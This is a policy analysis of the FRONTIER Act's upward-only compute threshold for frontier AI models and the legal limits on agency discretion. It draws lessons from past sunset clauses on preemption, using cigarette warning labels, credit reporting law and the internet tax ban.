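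A more basic objection is that the gains may come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. Developers who stay small would then benefit less, and danger below the threshold would grow more slowly. But a run of 10^24 operations is not small by that study's standards, since its experiments stopped at 10^18. Epoch AI calculated the yearly gain those experiments imply at 10^23 and got the 2.23-fold figure in the table's first row. At that rate, the 2029 model is still at less than a tenth of the threshold.

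The direction of the drift is much clearer than its speed, so a statute that cut the threshold by a fixed factor every year would probably soon be wrong. This is a good reason to give someone discretion over the threshold.

### Section 3(f) allows only increases

Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the coverage thresholds, and must set each one at the level best calculated to cover only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The factors to consider include "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Algorithmic advances are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold, but because the section authorizes only increases, they can only be a reason to leave it unchanged.

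Suppose a model trained in 2026 with slightly more than 10^26 operations could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Under the bill, its developer would have to report on the model and on any critical safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model in an emergency. Now suppose another company builds a model with the same ability in 2029 using 3.7 × 10^24 operations. If that company has trained nothing larger, it would not have to file any reports. The emergency power covers only frontier models, so unless the new model was derived from one already under an order, officials would have to improvise with other laws, as they did with export controls in June 2026.

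The review every two years wouldn't help, because an Under Secretary who knew about the 2029 model could still comply with the law by finding that no increase was warranted and publishing the reasons.

The criteria are also circular. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and a frontier model as one above the compute threshold. Read literally, no model below the threshold can present catastrophic risk, whatever it can do. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, every model between 10^26 and 10^27 would stop presenting catastrophic risk by definition, so the test could never show that an increase had gone too far. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading. The sponsors could fix this by having section 3(f) refer to the harms themselves, whichever foundation model they come from (the bill's term for a general-purpose model of any size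 is "foundation model").

The circularity might help the states. Section 9's bar on audit rules depends on catastrophic risk, so on the literal reading California could require an audit of the 2029 model, though perhaps not an incident report. The developer would argue that Congress chose 10^26 deliberately and so impliedly preempted state rules for smaller models. Neither side could be confident of winning.

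It is also unclear whether a later Under Secretary could reverse an increase. An agency can ordinarily repeal a rule it has the power to issue, and repeal would restore the original threshold of 10^26. But a company could argue that repeal is a decrease, which the section does not authorize. If that argument succeeded, only Congress could reverse an increase.

### The case for letting the number only rise

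Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill was right to focus on a "handful of companies". Allowing the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold protects that focus. Small firms, universities and other developers that plan to stay below 10^26 don't have to worry that a new rule will cover their models halfway through training. The Under Secretary also can't use a technical update to extend the standard to much of the industry, an expansion that many members of Congress would want to vote on themselves.

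Another argument is that models of a given ability may become less dangerous over time. By 2029 software companies may have fixed the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, and models of that ability may be so common, including abroad, that reports from one more developer add little. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Barnett, who works at MIRI, is discussing an international ban on training above the threshold, which is far stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act. Yet he accepts that if algorithms keep improving, thresholds will eventually become unworkable, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train such a model.

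These reasons justify limiting decreases, but not ruling them out. Congress could set a minimum, such as 10^24, and bar the Under Secretary from going below it. The bill already delays any change to a threshold for at least 180 days after the final rule, and a decrease could follow the same timetable. The revenue and spending thresholds also protect small firms, which would have only the basic reporting duties even if the compute threshold fell. A decrease would affect large developers more, because their frameworks must cover all their frontier models, and a lower threshold would add their smaller ones.

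The argument from declining danger may prove right for some abilities, but section 3(f) settles the question before there is evidence to judge it.

### Recommending a change or making one

Legislators who distrust agency discretion can ask officials to recommend changes rather than make them. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether and how the legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it. The June draft of the Great American AI Act similarly assigned a federal official to advise. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act provides for rulemaking, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

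An adviser can recommend raising or lowering the threshold, but legislators decide whether to change it. If they ignore the advice, the threshold stays the same. This matters less in California, where the legislature passed SB 53 only in 2025 and can amend it by ordinary legislation. Congress might take years to act on a recommendation, and under a federal ceiling the states would have to wait too.

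The FRONTIER Act gives no one the power to lower the threshold and requires no one to tell Congress when it should be lowered. A small amendment could require the published review to address whether each threshold is too high or too low. This would give the Under Secretary no new power over companies, so the usual objections to expanding an agency's power wouldn't apply.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

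A capability trigger applies a law to any model that passes a stated test, such as guiding a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. It would cover the 2029 model however little computation its developer had used. But it would take effect later than a compute trigger, because nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, at least in part. The FRONTIER Act covers a company as soon as it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model.

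Someone must also choose the tests and run them on models that the law doesn't yet cover. Ho and colleagues caution that benchmark scores depend on the prompt, the tools available to the model and how much computation it may use to answer. A single index of general ability can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular areas. A model could be mediocre overall but excellent at virology. In Ho and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that used images.

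Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen but not rely on them alone, a view common among researchers who also want capability evaluations. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring a large developer's framework to assess whether each of its frontier models has a dangerous capability. But a compute screen works only if the threshold is low enough to catch the dangerous models. Congress could set a low threshold above which developers must run standard tests and report the results, and reserve heavier duties for models that do worryingly well. A threshold of 10^25 operations could cover a few hundred models by the end of 2028, which is manageable if the tests are cheap. Alternatively, Congress could let the Under Secretary designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can under the EU AI Act.

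### How precise a grant of power must be

Any power to lower the threshold would have to survive a lawsuit from the newly covered companies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now interpret the statute themselves. The Court also recognized that Congress may deliberately give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or do what is "appropriate". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within that discretion and gave sound reasons.

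An Under Secretary who lowered the threshold by citing the criteria in section 3(f) would almost certainly lose in court, because Congress wrote "increase". Agencies had little freedom to change statutory numbers even under *Chevron*. The Clean Air Act requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. When the Environmental Protection Agency extended the permits to greenhouse gases, it raised the thresholds for those gases to 75,000 and 100,000 tons to avoid regulating vast numbers of small sources. The Supreme Court held in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that the agency could not rewrite clear numerical thresholds to make its program workable.

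In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court read a power to "modify" a requirement as covering only moderate changes. A cut from 10^26 to 10^24 is a hundredfold, so a bill that let the Under Secretary "modify" the threshold would invite a challenge. Letting the Under Secretary "increase or decrease" it within a stated range would be much safer. The stated range would also help under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance.

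The Constitution separately limits how much lawmaking power Congress may delegate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied that limit to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service with charges on telecommunications companies. The statute caps neither the fund nor the charges, and it describes universal service as "an evolving level" of services that the Federal Communications Commission must revisit as technology advances. The Court upheld the arrangement, 6 to 3, because Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. A power to move a compute threshold up or down, within a range and for a stated purpose, should pass that test easily.

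The result would probably be the same even though willfully violating an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act is a crime and a lower threshold would expose more developers to such orders. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld the Attorney General's power to add drugs temporarily to the list of controlled substances, and so make it a crime to manufacture them. The circular definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger liability, since a challenger could argue that a standard any threshold would satisfy gives the agency no guidance.

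However, a precise range written into the statute can also go out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that requires 10^26 operations in 2026 will reach a minimum of 10^24 in about four years. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, it will get there in two.

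## Cigarette warnings: a federal label unchanged for decades

Every cigarette pack sold in the United States in 2026 carries a health warning that Congress wrote in 1984. States may not require a better one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained some power over the warnings in 2009 but has twice failed to replace them. Congress did update the statute quickly once, in its first few years, when part of it had an expiry date.

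### The 1965 act and its deadline

The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required every cigarette pack to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It barred state and federal bodies from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on packs, or any such statement in advertisements for properly labeled cigarettes. Congress wanted to inform the public, but also to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules. Such rules were already pending, according to Justice Stevens's Supreme Court opinion in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992).

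The bar on other pack warnings had no end date, but the provisions on advertising expired on July 1, 1969. In February 1969 the Federal Communications Commission announced that it would propose banning cigarette advertisements from radio and television if Congress let the act expire, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. In May the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed requiring a warning in cigarette advertisements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009).

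The companies now needed a new law. A lawyer in the *Cipollone* case later told the U.S. Supreme Court that the industry again asked Congress to preempt state rules, and that Congress again agreed. The industry also said it would accept an end to all radio and television advertising by September 1970, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*.

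The *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970), signed on April 1, 1970, banned broadcast cigarette advertising after January 1, 1971. It also changed the pack warning from "May Be Hazardous" to "Is Dangerous" and attributed it to the Surgeon General. In return, the cigarette companies got a broader preemption clause with no expiry date, which barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising or promotion.

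Congress froze the FTC's proposal only until July 1971, after which the FTC could adopt a rule if it gave Congress six months' notice. Advertisements began to carry required health warnings in 1972.

The expiry date worked, though Congress acted nine months late. It backdated the new preemption clause to July 1, 1969, so a state that had regulated advertising during the gap would have lost its rule. The date mattered more because two agencies had proposals waiting, which gave the companies more to fear from a lapse and more reason to give up television advertising.

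The 1969 bargain suggests another way a sunset on AI preemption could end. Congress could renew the law with stronger federal duties but drop the expiry date to win industry support. The first deadline would then have improved the law, but Congress would face no later ones.

### What the broader clause blocked

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette makers under New Jersey law, and the Supreme Court had to decide which of their claims the federal acts barred. It held that the 1965 clause only stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring particular warnings, so a smoker could still sue for damages. But most of the justices agreed that the 1969 wording barred claims that later advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings. Claims of fraud, conspiracy and broken promises could proceed.

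Buzbee values lawsuits as a safeguard because they can expose risks that regulators have missed. The preemption clause removed part of that safeguard. Smokers could still sue a cigarette company for lying, but not because its advertising said too little about the risks.

In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Court held that the clause preempted Massachusetts's ban on outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The state argued that the ban was a zoning measure that did not regulate the content of advertisements, but the Court reasoned that a concern about children seeing cigarette advertisements is a concern about smoking and health.

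Federal law preempted state rules only on what companies said about health and how they promoted cigarettes. States kept most of their other powers over tobacco, such as banning sales to minors and restricting smoking in public places. But limiting preemption in this way did not keep the warnings current.

### Four warnings that only Congress could change

In 1984 Congress replaced the single warning with four rotating ones. They say that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema and may complicate pregnancy; that quitting greatly reduces serious risks; that smoking while pregnant may injure the fetus; and that cigarette smoke contains carbon monoxide. None says that cigarettes are addictive. Manufacturers typically print them on the side of the pack, where they cover about 5% of its surface, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v.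 Food & Drug Administration* (Smith, 2024).

States could not strengthen these warnings, and no agency could revise them. Congress instead relied on advice from regular reports. The 1965 and 1969 acts required yearly reports with recommendations for legislation, and the 1984 law required a report on smoking every two years, according to a note in the compiled *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act*. California's SB 53 and the June draft of the Great American AI Act use the same method for their definitions.

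The reports did little to force Congress to act. Congress changed the wording in 1970, 1984 and 2009, after about 5, 14 and 25 years. An expiry date forced a decision only in the shortest interval. Three intervals can't prove much, but they are what one would expect if Congress mostly responds to deadlines.

Expert criticism didn't speed up an update either. In 1994 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, called the warnings "woefully deficient" by public-health standards. It blamed a compromise with an industry that wanted to avoid state regulation and lawsuits. In *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007), a second institute committee found the warnings "unnoticed and stale".

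### Evidence that the warnings had stopped working

In 1995 researchers asked Canadian and American students to recall what was on a cigarette pack. Health warnings came up in 83% of the Canadians' answers and 7% of the Americans', according to *Warning Labels and Packaging* (Ferrence, Hammond and Fong, 2007), a review of the evidence for the second committee. Canada's warnings were then text on the front of the pack, without pictures, so moving and enlarging the American text might have helped a good deal.

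A later survey followed more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. By then, Canadian packs carried picture warnings. When asked where they got health information, 85% of Canadian smokers mentioned cigarette packs, compared with 47% of Americans. Canadian packs also warned that smoking causes impotence, and Canadian smokers were more than twice as likely to know this as smokers in the other countries.

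Countries differ in many ways besides their labels, so comparing them at a single point in time provides weak evidence. Britain offers a better test because it enlarged its text warnings in 2003 while the other three countries made no change. Compared with smokers in those countries, British smokers became more likely to notice the warnings, think about the risks and forgo a cigarette.

Experiments can isolate the effect of pictures. *Impact of Tobacco-Related Health Warning Labels across Socioeconomic, Race and Ethnic Groups* reports an experiment in which 3,371 American smokers saw either text warnings or text with pictures. The odds of intending to quit were 30% higher with pictures (95% confidence interval: 10% to 53%). Smokers also found the picture warnings more credible. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015) found 37 studies that made the same kind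 of comparison, with 33,613 participants in all.

Even good warnings lose their effect over time. In a 1999 survey, more than half of Canadians agreed that this had happened to warnings introduced five years earlier. Canada added pictures in 2001 and changed the content in 2012 and 2024, according to *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings*. The American text did not change over the same period.

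The evidence on smoking itself is thinner. Ferrence and colleagues found few studies of behavior, and much of the evidence they found is self-reported. For example, a fifth of Canadian smokers said the pictures made them smoke less. Drovandi, Teague and colleagues (2019), in *Smoker perceptions of health warnings on cigarette packaging and cigarette sticks*, surveyed 678 smokers in the same four countries. Participants in all four thought pack warnings did little to prompt quitting, partly because smokers had become used to the warnings.

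The studies provide strong evidence that the American label had stopped informing people. They don't establish how many smokers would have quit with a better one, and the lack of that evidence later hurt the FDA in court.

### What Congress changed in 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over tobacco and prescribed nine new warnings, including "Cigarettes are addictive" and "Smoking can kill you". Each warning, with a color picture chosen by the FDA, was to fill the top half of the front and back of the pack. The FDA could also "adjust" the text, format and pictures if it found that a change would improve public understanding of the risks.

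Supporters expected this to end the need for Congress to rewrite the label. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, said the FDA would be able to revise the warnings "without additional congressional approval" as the science changed.

Congress also amended the U.S. Code to give states back the power to restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content. Federal law would no longer preempt a rule like the one Massachusetts lost in 2001, though such a rule would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Packs remained under federal control. The Institute of Medicine's 2007 committee had recommended a similar division, with uniform national rules for packaging and room for stricter state rules on local marketing.

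Under the act, the new warnings would take effect fifteen months after the FDA issued its picture rule, and manufacturers had to keep using the 1984 text until then. A dispute over the pictures could therefore delay the nine new written warnings, even though hardly anyone objected to them.

### Two picture rules in court

The FDA issued its first rule in 2011. It paired the statute's exact words with pictures, including a dead body and a crying woman, and added a telephone number for help with quitting. Five companies sued, arguing that the government was forcing them to convey its message. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed and struck the rule down. It held that the pictures were meant to provoke emotion rather than give facts, and it found no evidence that they would reduce smoking, the FDA's stated purpose.

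The same year, another appeals court upheld the act itself. It found the facts in the written warnings undisputed and saw no reason a picture could not be factual too.

The FDA then spent more than seven years on a second proposal, and issued the final rule in March 2020 only after health groups sued over the delay. This time it said the warnings were meant to improve public understanding, and said explicitly that it did not aim to reduce smoking. It also rewrote most of the warnings and increased their number from nine to eleven. The Surgeon General had linked smoking to eleven more diseases in 2014, and the new warnings covered diabetes and cataracts, among other conditions.

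The FDA set a start date of June 18, 2021, which was postponed repeatedly as the companies litigated, Convenience Store News reported. A Texas judge found the rule unconstitutional in 2022. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that ruling in March 2024 and upheld the warnings as factual and uncontroversial. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

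The companies turned to their other arguments, and in 2025 the Texas judge postponed the rule because the FDA probably lacked the power to add warnings. The Fifth Circuit affirmed on August 18, 2026. Willett (2026) wrote in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* that Congress listed nine warnings, and that to "adjust" is to modify something that already exists. The ruling is preliminary and leaves open whether the FDA may rewrite the nine, but it makes an eleven-warning rule very unlikely to survive in that court.

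A judge in Georgia had read the same statute the other way. The 2009 act had added an exception to the preemption clause for "additional or different statements" required by the FDA, and the Georgia judge thought this let the agency change the number of warnings. Willett replied that the exception only protects warnings the FDA can require under some other provision. The Georgia judge nonetheless threw out the whole rule in 2025, because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the comment period. The FDA's appeal was still pending in August 2026. Both decisions would probably have to be overturned before any picture warning could appear, according to JD Supra's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit*.

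In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026), Robert Califf, who led the FDA during part of the litigation, calls the choice between nine and eleven warnings trivial compared with the lives at stake. His frustration is understandable, because by his count 140 countries require picture warnings. However, the FDA chose to add two warnings to the statutory list of nine, which gave the companies an argument they would not otherwise have had.

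### How much of the delay came from preemption

The table divides the four decades according to what kept the 1984 text on packs.

| Years | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1985–2009 | Only Congress could change the text |
| 2009–2011 | FDA was writing its first picture rule |
| 2011–2012 | Compelled-speech lawsuit, which the FDA lost |
| 2012–2020 | FDA was preparing a second rule |
| 2020–2024 | Compelled-speech lawsuit, which the FDA eventually won |
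| Since 2024 | Lawsuits over the FDA's statutory power and its procedure |

Litigation caused none of the delay in the first 24 years, because there was no new rule to challenge. Preemption kept anyone else from making up for Congress's inaction, though it didn't cause that inaction. Some states might well have acted, since the prospect of varied state rules was the reason for preemption.

Compelled-speech lawsuits account for roughly a third of the delay after 2009. The FDA's own slowness between the two rules accounts for more, although the agency went back to do more research because it lost in court in 2012.

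Preemption still kept states from updating the warnings in those years. In 2013, Massachusetts could not have required packs to say "Cigarettes are addictive", even though Congress had approved the sentence. Without preemption, a state that required picture warnings would have met the same First Amendment objections as the FDA, but one that required only the plain sentence would probably have won in court, because the companies have accepted that the 1984 text warnings are factual and uncontroversial. If Congress had let the nine written warnings take effect on a fixed date, with pictures to follow, the written warnings could have been on packs since about 2010.

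### Which delays would recur for AI disclosure

The early delay, which did not involve litigation, is the most likely to recur. If a new kind of AI failure fell outside the FRONTIER Act's fixed definition of a critical safety incident, only Congress could require companies to report it, just as only Congress could change the 1984 warnings.

Compelled-speech challenges are also likely, but they should succeed less often against AI reports than they did against the first picture warnings. Under a test Smith draws from earlier cases, the government may require a commercial disclosure if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, serves a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome. The Fifth Circuit has rejected First Amendment challenges to rules requiring social media companies to disclose how they moderate content and public companies to explain why they buy back their own shares, although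 it struck down the buyback rule on other grounds. A rule requiring an AI developer to publish its test results or describe its security measures looks similar. The developer would describe its own conduct in its own words and would not have to cover half of its product with a government message, as the picture warnings would have required.

Requirements to publish a judgment are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Smith notes that the government may not make a company weigh many factors under community standards and then publish its verdict. A developer could raise the same objection to a duty to assess whether its model presents catastrophic risk, a question on which experts disagree. The government would answer that such an assessment rests on technical evidence, not community standards. The outcome could depend on the court, since the D.C. Circuit took a much narrower view of factual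 disclosure in 2012 than the Fifth Circuit did in 2024. Regulators could lower the legal risk by asking for the tests, the results and the developer's reasons, without prescribing a conclusion.

Officials would also have to choose a stated purpose carefully. The first picture rule failed partly because the FDA said it would reduce smoking and could not prove it. The FDA said the second rule was meant only to inform the public, and the Fifth Circuit then cited that modest aim as a reason postponing the rule would do little harm. An AI agency that promised fewer catastrophes would find that even harder to prove, because catastrophes are rare.

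Disputes over the wording of the agency's power are the easiest to prevent. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to "update" the requirements for safety frameworks as "necessary or appropriate", which is considerably broader than "adjust". An explicit power to add, remove or replace requirements would be safer still. That power belongs in its own section, because the Fifth Circuit refused to find such a power in a preemption clause.

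Even if the power to update is well drafted, a judge could still postpone an update. The Fifth Circuit treated the cost of complying with the picture rule as irreparable harm, since companies cannot recover such costs from the government, and it let one district judge suspend the rule nationwide. An AI developer could make the same argument against almost any new requirement. Meanwhile, the old federal rule and the bar on state law would both stay in force. Congress could write the bar to lift for any subject on which a court has suspended the federal update. Companies would then have to weigh the benefit of a long lawsuit against the risk of new state rules.

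## Preemption with an expiry date: credit reporting and internet taxes

The 1969 tobacco deadline led Congress to pass a stronger law, but that law's preemption clause had no end date. Congress has since put expiry dates on two other bars on state law, one on credit reporting and one on internet taxes, and eventually made both bars permanent. The credit reporting deadline first led to months of hearings and a set of new consumer protections. Congress mostly responded to the internet tax deadline by extending it.

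### The credit reporting trial of 1996

Credit bureaus collect records of how people pay their debts and sell those records to lenders, insurers and employers. Until 1996, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 displaced only inconsistent state laws, so states could add stricter requirements. Amendments that year barred them from doing so in seven areas, including the contents of credit reports, the duties of lenders that supply the information, and the sharing of customer data among companies under common ownership.

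The bar on state laws was supposed to be a trial. Business groups had asked Congress to preempt state laws "while a new Federal law demonstrated its effectiveness", as Senator Richard Bryan put it (quoted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws*, 2025). When the House debated an earlier version of the bill in 1994, Representative Joseph Kennedy said that if the federal law was failing consumers after eight years, he expected states to "step in once again and do the job". The final version set the bar to expire on January 1, 2004, a little over seven years after enactment.

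The expiry clause was narrow. *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Welborn, 2003) explains that a state law would escape preemption only if the state enacted it after that date, declared that it supplemented the federal act, and gave consumers greater protection. If Congress did nothing, states could again pass stronger protections, and consumers would keep their existing protections because the federal duties on credit bureaus and lenders had no end date.

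### What each side wanted in 2003

Banks, insurers and credit unions wanted the bar made permanent. Credit unions told House members that without it their customers would face slower approvals and more expensive loans, according to CU Times' *FACT Act Passes House by Wide Margin, ID Theft Safeguards Included* (2003). Insurance Journal's *Senate Addresses Consumer Interests in the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003) reported that the Bush administration called making the bar permanent a priority.

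In *Recommendations to Improve the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Mierzwinski (2003) testified for eleven consumer groups that wanted the bar to end and the federal rules to improve. They asked for free credit reports, a stronger right to sue, and better ways to correct errors. One study had found that errors were common enough to push at least 8 million Americans into more expensive loans. If Congress extended the bar anyway, the groups wanted a new expiry date two to four years away. Mierzwinski doubted that, without one, Congress would overcome its inertia and review the law again.

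State officials disagreed about whether the bar should expire. At the House Committee on Financial Services' June hearing, *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003), Julie Brill, an assistant attorney general of Vermont, asked Congress on behalf of the states' attorneys general to let it expire. Vermont had passed its own credit reporting law after contractors for the bureaus misread town records in the early 1990s and listed entire towns as tax delinquents. The state bank supervisors generally opposed federal preemption, but they wanted this bar made permanent because they thought uniform credit data was worth the loss of state authority.

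The seven-year trial produced surprisingly little evidence about preemption itself. Representative Paul Kanjorski cited a forecast, commissioned by a financial trade group, that losing uniform standards would cut national output by 2%. Bernie Sanders, then Vermont's only House member, replied with a study that a bank witness had offered in favor of preemption. It showed that the share of credit card balances charged more than 18% interest fell from over 70% in 1990 to 34% in 1993, before preemption began. Brill pointed out that Vermont, which had kept some stricter rules, had the second-lowest car loan rates in the country.

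None of this isolates the effect of the bar, because it applied nationwide from the start and the exceptions for older laws in Vermont, Massachusetts and California were too narrow to make those states a fair comparison. Congress had set a date for judging the bar but had not arranged a way to measure its effect.

### What the FACT Act traded

The industry had a specific reason to worry about California, where the governor signed a law in August 2003 restricting the sharing of customer data among affiliated companies. The San Francisco Chronicle's *New state privacy law threatened* noted that the federal bar on such laws would end on January 1. Consumer groups were also trying to put a stricter rule on the state's March 2004 ballot. Tobacco companies had faced a similar threat in 1969, when two federal agencies had proposals pending.

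Senate Banking Committee chairman Richard Shelby openly used the deadline to bargain. He would add preemption to his bill only in exchange for more consumer protections, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Shelby Dangles Preemption for Tougher Privacy Rules in FCRA* (2003). The House passed its version 392 to 30, and the Senate passed its own 95 to 2. President Bush signed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, or FACT Act, on December 4. Regulators then made the new preemption provisions effective on December 31, one day before the old ones would have expired (Federal Reserve Board, 2003).

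The companies got permanent preemption, while consumers got a free credit report every year, the right to place fraud alerts in their files, and a way to block entries that resulted from identity theft. Consumers could also see their credit scores for a fee. Merchants had to shorten card numbers on printed receipts, and lenders had to tell customers when a credit report had led to worse terms.

These were real gains, though most had started in the states. Six states already guaranteed free reports, and Georgia guaranteed two a year. Mierzwinski told the Senate that nearly every reform the House was considering copied an earlier state law.

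Many of the new protections also preempted state laws. Welborn lists free reports, fraud alerts, the blocking of fraudulent entries, card receipts and the disposal of records among the subjects where federal law now displaced similar state laws. Representative Barbara Lee warned during the House debate that the bill would wipe out seven existing California laws, including one that gave identity theft victims a free report every month. So some of the federal duties that industry accepted in return for permanent preemption also extended that preemption.

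The House voted 310 to 112 against keeping a deadline on preemption. Kanjorski had supported preemption for three Congresses and wanted to extend it, but he told the House he didn't think it should be permanent, according to the Congressional Record's *Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2003). His rejected amendment would have ended it after nine years. Senators also voted 70 to 24 against an amendment to preserve California's approach to affiliate sharing, according to CU Times' *Senators Usher FCRA Renewal, ID Theft Legislation Onto Conference* (2003).

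### Twenty years of argument over a permanent clause

Mierzwinski's prediction that Congress would not review the act again was slightly too pessimistic. In 2018 Congress made credit freezes free nationwide. A freeze stops a bureau from releasing a person's file to new lenders, so a thief can't easily borrow in that person's name. The vote came a year after a breach at Equifax, one of the three national bureaus, exposed the records of more than 140 million people. Mierzwinski later said in *Testimony- Credit Scoring and FCRA* that Congress protects consumers only after a disaster or after several states have acted. The 2018 law also added credit freezes to the list of preempted subjects, so the next improvement to them will have to come from Congress.

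Nobody has settled how much the clause preempts. It bars state requirements "with respect to any subject matter regulated under" particular sections of the act, one of which limits how long bad debts and other negative entries may stay on a report. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau read this narrowly, saying that states could not change the time limits but could keep whole categories of information, such as medical debts or arrest records, off credit reports. The Bureau withdrew that interpretation in May 2025, and in October it adopted its current view that the clause displaces any state law on the contents of credit reports. It argues that it would be absurd if a state could not limit an entry to a single day but could ban it entirely.

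The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concedes that its view is not binding and that three federal appeals court decisions, from 2015, 2022 and 2023, support the narrow reading. It relies on older rulings that support a broad reading, including a 2009 decision from the court that decided the 2015 case. A state that wants to keep medical debt off credit reports can therefore expect a lawsuit, and the outcome may depend on which court hears it.

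Congress could resolve the question with one sentence of legislation. Under Kanjorski's amendment, it would have faced a renewal vote around 2013. If it had kept the same interval, it would have faced another in the early 2020s, when states were moving to restrict medical debt on credit reports. A deadline wouldn't have guaranteed a clear answer, but companies that wanted the clause renewed would have had to ask Congress for one.

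### Eight extensions of the internet tax ban

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access. It also barred taxes that treated online commerce worse than other commerce. A grandfather clause let states keep their existing taxes on access. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) notes that people often confuse the act with the separate dispute over whether states could make out-of-state sellers collect sales tax.

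The original ban lasted three years. Congress extended it eight times before making it permanent.

| Enacted | New end date | Type of law | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | November 1, 2003 | Separate bill | Nothing of substance |
| December 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Separate bill | Exception for internet phone calls, new grandfather terms, a study |
| October 2007 | November 1, 2014 | Separate bill | New definition of internet access |
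| September 2014 | December 11, 2014 | Stopgap spending law | Nothing |
| December 2014 | October 1, 2015 | Full-year spending law | Nothing |
| September 2015 | December 11, 2015 | Stopgap spending law | Nothing |
| December 2015 | December 22, 2015 | Stopgap spending law | Nothing |
| December 2015 | October 1, 2016 | Full-year spending law | Nothing |
| February 2016 | None | Trade law | Grandfathered taxes to end by June 30, 2020 |

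Congress reconsidered the ban in much depth only when extending it in 2004 and 2007. The 2004 law let states continue taxing phone calls made over the internet, a service that had barely existed in 1998. It also ordered the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to study how the ban affected state revenue and the spread of broadband, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). Congress therefore had a study to consult before the next deadline, unlike in the credit reporting trial. For the next three years, lawmakers debated whether to extend the ban, make it permanent or let it lapse.

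The 2004 renewal was also 13 months late. The ban had lapsed in November 2003, and Congress backdated the extension to cover the gap, as it had backdated the cigarette law.

The five extensions of 2014 and 2015 show almost no sign of review. Each was a provision in a law that kept the government funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015) and a later Congressional Research Service (2015) update. One lasted 11 days. A member of Congress who thought the ban was outdated could oppose it only by voting against the whole spending bill.

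The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* argued that states should decide for themselves whether to tax internet service. A presentation hosted by NCSL, the national association of state legislatures, warned that losing the grandfather clause would endanger revenue in every state, because internet providers might use the ban to challenge other old taxes they pay.

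In 2014 some senators tried to bargain with a bill that would have extended the ban for ten years and let states collect sales tax from out-of-state online sellers, which state governments badly wanted, but it failed. Congress made the ban permanent in 2016 through a trade enforcement law that the Senate passed 75 to 20, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Congress enacts permanent ban on state and local internet taxes* (2016). That law gave the states no new power over online sales. States that already taxed internet access got about four years to stop, which Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent* (2016) describes as a complete phase-out of the grandfather clause.

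The deadline gave states little leverage here because the ban was popular with voters and extending it cost Congress nothing, since the lost revenue belonged to states and cities. There was also no federal standard to improve. In 2003 Shelby could ask lenders to accept new duties, but the internet tax law imposed no duties on companies and only blocked taxes.

### Do sunsets force a real review?

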